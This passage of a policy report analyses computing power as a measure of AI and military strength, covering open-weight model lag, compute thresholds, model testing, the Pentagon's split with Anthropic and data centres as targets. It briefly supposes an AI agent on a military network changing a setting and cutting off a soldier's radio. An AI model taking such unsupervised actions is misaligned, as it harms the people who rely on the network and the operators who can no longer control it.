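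Computing power becomes a more misleading measure as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that better methods may make it necessary to watch smaller clusters. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 30,000 chips about three months to train would take roughly 3,000 chips the same time two years later. Sites of that size are far more common and much easier to hide.

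### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between the best closed and open-weight models is a real-world test of how much compute matters, because Chinese companies develop most of the leading open-weight models and China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI used an index of many benchmarks and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

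Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cyber skills. Barry compared models for Epoch AI in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that an earlier Z.ai model from June matched a closed model from February on short tasks, but on long attacks it matched only a closed model from the previous November. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

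| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmark scores | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

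The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If developers in both countries used the same methods and the same share of their chips, China's best model would be about nine months behind the best American one. This estimate assumes that each year the leading developers' compute grows 4.2-fold and methods improve threefold, so their effective compute grows 12.6-fold. It is rough, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and no single developer has all of its country's chips.

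Most of the measured lags are shorter than nine months. This may mean that compute matters less than its advocates think, and that skilled engineers can make up for a shortage. Raschka's other figure supports this reading. Amazon has far more chips than Kimi's developer, but its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. However, Amazon may have trained Ergo on only a small part of its chips.

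The other reading is that the leaders' compute makes the followers' progress possible. Leaders spend compute on experiments that fail, and followers can then copy the methods that worked and train on the leaders' output. This explains why open-weight models come close to the lead but don't take it. In September 2026, the top four models in Mozilla's ranking were closed and the next four were open. This reading also fits the longer lag on private benchmarks, since a developer can't prepare for questions it has never seen.

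Copying fits the evidence better, but it can't be the whole explanation. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is surprised that the closed models' lead did not grow, given how much more compute their developers have. He expects closed developers to pull ahead where they can train directly on feedback from their users, which followers can't easily copy. A long pause by the leaders would be a good test of how much copying matters. If the followers kept improving at the same rate, copying would matter much less than it seems to.

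Staying close behind the leaders also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and four of them come from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Huawei. Even if the lag is short, a group with a few hundred chips may not be able to build a near-frontier model, but it can download one. A security analyst can use the leaders' compute to help predict when a dangerous skill will first appear, and the lag to estimate roughly when an actor's own lack of chips will stop offering much protection.

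### Is compute a mirage?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) go further than Hooker. They argue that American policy rests on the mistaken belief that the danger from AI rises with the compute used to train language models. They say officials wanted to prevent harm, chose compute as a measure because they could count it, and then treated the measure as the goal.

Gupta and Reddie's military examples are mostly small systems. Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. Zhousidun is a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Systems like these could help a cheap drone disable a ship that costs billions, and no limit on frontier training would stop them. Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied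 with American export rules.

The paper also argues that companies and diplomats could bargain over the number because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. For example, when officials withdrew the chip quotas in 2025, they did not address which military uses the quotas would have stopped.

The small systems are a good reason not to rely on training thresholds for weapons such as drones, but defenders of thresholds can reply that they never meant to cover such systems. Heim and Koessler want most AI rules to be independent of compute, and propose thresholds only for general-purpose models. These models matter most for skills such as hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was able to break into a network that an earlier model could not.

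The DeepSeek example is weaker because the company trained on H800s, which were nearly as good as the H100 but fell outside the 2022 rule. Its success shows that officials had set the limit badly, but leaves open what the company could have achieved without fast chips.

Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by effects. An AI system would count if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it could be used that way immediately or with trivial changes. A crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to find military targets would not count. This definition is closer to what governments care about, but companies could argue about whether an advantage is "decisive" as easily as about a numerical threshold. Agreeing on which changes are "trivial" would be just as hard, because sixteen chips can adapt a large model in less than a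 day.

### Testing the model instead

Gupta and Reddie propose continuous testing in a secure government facility. A chemical test, for example, would measure whether a model can design a new toxic molecule and a workable way to make it, not whether it can describe a known one. Testers would also vary the hardware to find out how many chips a dangerous task needs.

Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds but base them on test results. Chipmakers would have to lend new hardware for testing before getting an export licence, and owners of large datasets would have to provide samples. If a cluster of mid-range chips proved sufficient for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would update its limits. But a fast chip speeds up almost everything, so a test showing that it helps hackers would not be enough to decide whether to sell it.

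Testing a model directly avoids many of the errors described above, because the tester doesn't need to know whether the model's skill came from a huge training run, better methods or distillation. The EU's new powers allow such tests, and a US order of June 2026 provides for voluntary assessments of models' cyber abilities.

A test measures only what a model can do with the time, tools and compute testers allow. Failure is weak evidence of safety, especially when attempts are easy to repeat. A model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a success rate of about 22%. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. More run-time compute could raise the success rate.

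A test measures a model only as it was when it was tested. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, add tools or remove its safeguards, so testers would have to try the likely changes themselves and repeat the work as methods improve. A cyber assessment also doesn't cover biology or military planning.

Voluntary tests also miss developers who don't agree to take part. A Chinese company or a secret military laboratory has little reason to give American officials its model before release. An analyst may then have only chips, electricity and construction as evidence, and will get test results only after others have started using the model, if at all.

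## What stands between computing power and military strength?

Analysts who know how many chips a country has still need to work out how many its armed forces could use in a war. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. Yet in 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called compute "a bottleneck" and said the only thing that kept him awake at night was the fear of running out, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*.

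### Chips on the right network

Stanley said that during the campaign against Iran, use of the Pentagon's networks roughly quadrupled and AI agents there processed 894 million tokens a day. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP a day to process that many tokens. Five H100s could supply this at 40% utilisation, or about 20 at the 10% that might be more realistic when a model is generating text. Even if agents accounted for only a hundredth of the Pentagon's real demand, 2,000 chips would be enough, or one in 7,000 of the chips in the United States.

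A national chip shortage is therefore unlikely to be causing the bottleneck. Secret work has to run on separate networks, and Stanley said the Pentagon was looking for more capacity at every level of classification. Separation also wastes chips, because one network can't use another's idle ones. If three networks each need 100 chips at their busiest hour and 20 the rest of the time, and their busy hours never coincide, a shared pool of 140 chips would serve all three, while separate networks would need 300 in total.

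In a long war, a government could take over civilian chips. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of commercial ones, and China's 2010 mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property. But a legal claim on a commercial data centre doesn't make it secure enough for secrets. The spy agencies behind the $9 billion request had to wait for suitable data halls even though funding was on the way. Translation, logistics and other work that involves few secrets could move to civilian chips much sooner, so the share of a country's compute that its forces could use depends partly on how much they classify.

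### The dispute with Anthropic

A military also needs a supplier's permission to use the best closed models. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the company's contract barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude in it. In mid-March, Stanley said the transition would take more than a month to start, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon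 Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Scientific American reports that replacing a model takes a long time because engineers have to remove it from each system piece by piece, and its successor has to pass strict security reviews before it handles classified data. Each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so users who have spent months learning what to check in one need time to learn this for the next.

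Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier, and Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. Hegseth's six-month deadline had already passed. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no effect on operations. Pentagon users now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

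Michael and Sankar both have reasons to call the replacement of Claude a success. Two weeks after Sankar's statement, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted that the military had found an adequate replacement. But the two press reports they link to as evidence of trouble removing Claude date from March, before most of the work was done. The migration is probably finished or nearly finished. It is less clear how well the new models perform, since Michael offered only an impression that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better and found Grok faster.

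The legal dispute has outlasted the migration. Hegseth had issued two designations against Anthropic, each under a different law. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

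The appeals judges disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its own terms as that kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse expected the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

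A January estimate that counted Anthropic's clusters as American military power would have been wrong by October. The whole country's compute would have been a better measure, because several other developers had enough to offer a substitute within about seven months, although that is a long time in a war. Companies have also withdrawn from military projects by choice, as Google did from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested.

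China's armed forces are less exposed to this problem. Chinese companies have little room to refuse the state, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's once a PLA unit has downloaded it.

### The June memorandum and the money

President Trump's main response to these problems was the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and gave officials a series of deadlines:

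| Subject | What officials had to produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A plan to give every national security agency adequate computing power, with high-security AI data centres and a test range | 3 September |
| Weapons | A new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons | 3 September |
| Models | Faster purchasing of the most advanced models, from several suppliers | 3 October |
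| Data | Exchanges through which agencies share data and models | 3 October |
| Staff | A training curriculum, and a reserve of outside AI experts | 3 October |
| Testing | Standard methods for testing AI systems | 3 October |

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a model the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

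Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees these clauses as a way to gain leverage over a technology the government neither owns nor can replicate. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both want Congress to stay involved. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against the loss of any one, but each extra model needs its own security review and a share of the scarce classified chips.

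The memorandum provides no funding. It makes the new data centres and the test range "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to fund them. On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defence. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) found no dedicated sum for the AI software that the memorandum requires. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details.

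The armed forces mostly buy AI software from their operations and maintenance budgets, which also pay for training and flying hours. The Iran war had already drained those budgets. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he discloses that it would benefit from the funding he wants. His account of the budget request is still useful. Without a dedicated budget line, commanders may still spend money on AI, but they may have to give up exercises or repairs to do so.

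### Data centres as targets

On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

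The attacks show that cheap drones can disable a data centre, but they are weak evidence that doing so hurts a military campaign. Amazon confirmed the damage but did not confirm that its data centres had a military role, and the American strikes continued for weeks afterwards.

An attacker can stop a large cluster without destroying the chips, by damaging its cooling equipment, transformers or generators. Anyone can find these on the satellite images that analysts use to estimate a site's computing power. Operators can add reinforced walls, jammers and air defences, but these are expensive and may fail against repeated drone attacks. A country with ten medium-sized sites could therefore keep more of its computing power through a war than one with the same number of chips in a single place.

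Location also matters because of what a host government might do. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that host countries could demand access to data or use the sites as leverage in a dispute. Estimating computing power by owner or by location would not show how many of the chips in these data centres the Pentagon could rely on in a crisis.

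Much military work doesn't need chips near the front. Bahrain is about 11,000 kilometres from Washington, and a signal in optical fibre makes the round trip in roughly 0.11 seconds, a harmless delay for staff planning the next day's strikes. Moving the work home protects the chips, but it makes the staff depend on cables and satellites that an enemy can also attack.

Lost chips could be harder to replace than to protect, because a war over Taiwan might stop production of most advanced chips. Both sides might then have to fight mainly with the chips they already had, so military planners have good reason to count installed chips as well as yearly sales.

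### Old networks, missing data and untrained staff

Armed forces that have chips and models still have to fit them into their existing systems and routines. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's network agency and its cyber defence command, said in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reports his warning that AI can now combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Old software therefore slows the adoption of AI and leaves more flaws for an enemy's AI to exploit.

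Stanton wants more automation, but he refuses to allow an agent on his network if the people in charge don't understand what it is doing. In his example, an agent could change a setting for a good technical reason and cut off an infantryman in combat whose radio depends on the network. To judge such a change, staff need to know how to program and how networks operate, and buying chips doesn't give them that knowledge.

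Military staff also face obstacles when using AI for ordinary office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August the Pentagon added the two models to GenAI.mil, its portal for AI tools. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official couldn't connect the portal to an inbox or build agents with it. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and access evidently varies, since trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Still, a twelvefold difference for the same person suggests that the surrounding software matters at least as much as the model.

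Sankar's figures for Maven point to much larger gains. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Palantir sells the system, and he gave no measure of how good the plans were. But even if he is right, faster planning speeds up a campaign only as far as the other steps allow. If planning takes up a share p of the time between finding a target and hitting it, and AI makes planning s times as fast, then:

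overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Cutting planning from two weeks to four hours makes it 84 times faster. If planning had been half of the total time, the whole process would become just under twice as fast.

At Sankar's rate, one planner could have prepared an average day's strikes in the campaign, about 340, in less than an hour and a half. So something other than planning must have limited the number of strikes, most likely aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets. The White House's emergency request included $21 billion to rebuild munitions stocks. A country with more AI chips but fewer missiles might run out of missiles sooner.

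Chinese officers and defence researchers describe similar difficulties. Sam Bresnick of CSET read dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The officers and researchers worried about collecting and managing military data, about sensors and networks that might fail or be hacked in wartime, and about testing AI systems well enough to trust them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has little combat data of its own, while the United States has just recorded thousands of strikes.

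The articles predate the PLA's use of DeepSeek, and researchers who want funding have a reason to stress what is missing. But a better language model doesn't supply sonar recordings of American submarines or show how a Chinese network would hold up under attack.

The PLA also has doubts about its officers. For about a decade, its publications have complained of "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Such a commander might gain more from an AI adviser than an experienced American would, but he would also be less likely to notice when its advice was wrong.

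### Does leading matter less than spreading?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power by spreading through a whole economy over decades. In his account, the country that gains most is the one with a broad base of ordinary engineers who can put the technology to work, even if another country invented it.

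In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose faster by spreading machine tools through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers more widely. Ding also rates China noticeably lower at spreading new technology than at inventing it. If he is right, analysts who watch only frontier models and chips will overestimate China.

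His book is about economic power, but *Engines of Power* (2023), which he wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies the idea to armed forces. Its main example is electricity, which took decades to affect communications, ships and much else. Militaries that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry benefited most.

A few historical cases aren't enough to establish a general rule, and some military technologies hardly need to spread to be effective. A handful of nuclear weapons can deter an invasion even if the rest of the army is backward. Cyberattacks may be more like nuclear weapons than electricity in this respect, because a small team with the best model could break into many networks while the rest of its government still used old software.

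Very capable AI could also speed up adoption. AI agents can rewrite old software, find flaws in a network and teach people to use new tools, whereas electric motors couldn't rebuild factories by themselves. Agents helped modernise the software behind the RSA factoring records of September 2026, and they might do the same for the Pentagon's neglected systems.

How much this matters depends on which part of adoption takes longest. A lead in computing power is a bigger advantage when adoption is faster. Suppose one country gets a new capability nine months before its rival but needs 36 months to spread it through its forces, while the rival needs only 18. The rival finishes first, 27 months after the leader got the capability. If AI halves the adoption time in both countries, they both finish at 18 months. If AI cuts it to a quarter, the leader finishes at 9 months and the rival at 13.5.

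Evidence from 2026 suggests that some steps have sped up much more than others. Maven's users got new models within months, and planning may have become many times faster. But people still carry out security reviews, answer to courts and approve budgets, and Stanton insists on understanding an agent before he uses it. A government could skip some of these checks in an emergency, at the risk of fielding a system that fails in combat. For now, Ding's argument fits armies better than small cyber units.

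### What to add to a chip count

An assessor can track several of these obstacles directly:

| Indicator | Why it matters | Evidence on the United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips on each classified network | Secret work can't use the others | A bottleneck, according to Stanley |
| Delay between a model's public release and its classified use | A long delay can cancel a technical lead | CIA and NSA unable to use the newest ChatGPT |
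| Time needed to replace a supplier | Companies can refuse, fail or fall behind | About seven months for Claude |
| Number, location and protection of data centres | Concentrated or foreign sites are easier to lose | Three Amazon facilities damaged on 1 March |
| Condition of networks | Old software slows adoption and invites attack | Three decades of postponed maintenance |
| Staff able to supervise AI systems | Commanders can't safely use what nobody understands | New curriculum ordered in June |
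| Munitions and aircraft | They limit how many plans a force can carry out | $21 billion requested for munitions |

These indicators are easier to follow in the United States, where officials give interviews and companies sue the government. For China, an assessor could measure how long PLA units take to go from a request for bids to a working system, how often they repeat failed requests, and whether job advertisements seek people who can test AI or only people who can build it.

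Exercises may be the best evidence of how much computing power adds to either country's military strength, particularly exercises in which commanders lose their data links halfway through. A staff with AI might plan faster than one without it until the connection fails, and then do worse. Its computing power would then be worth much less against an enemy who can jam signals or cut cables. Armies rarely publish such results, but outsiders can sometimes see whether they hold the exercises.
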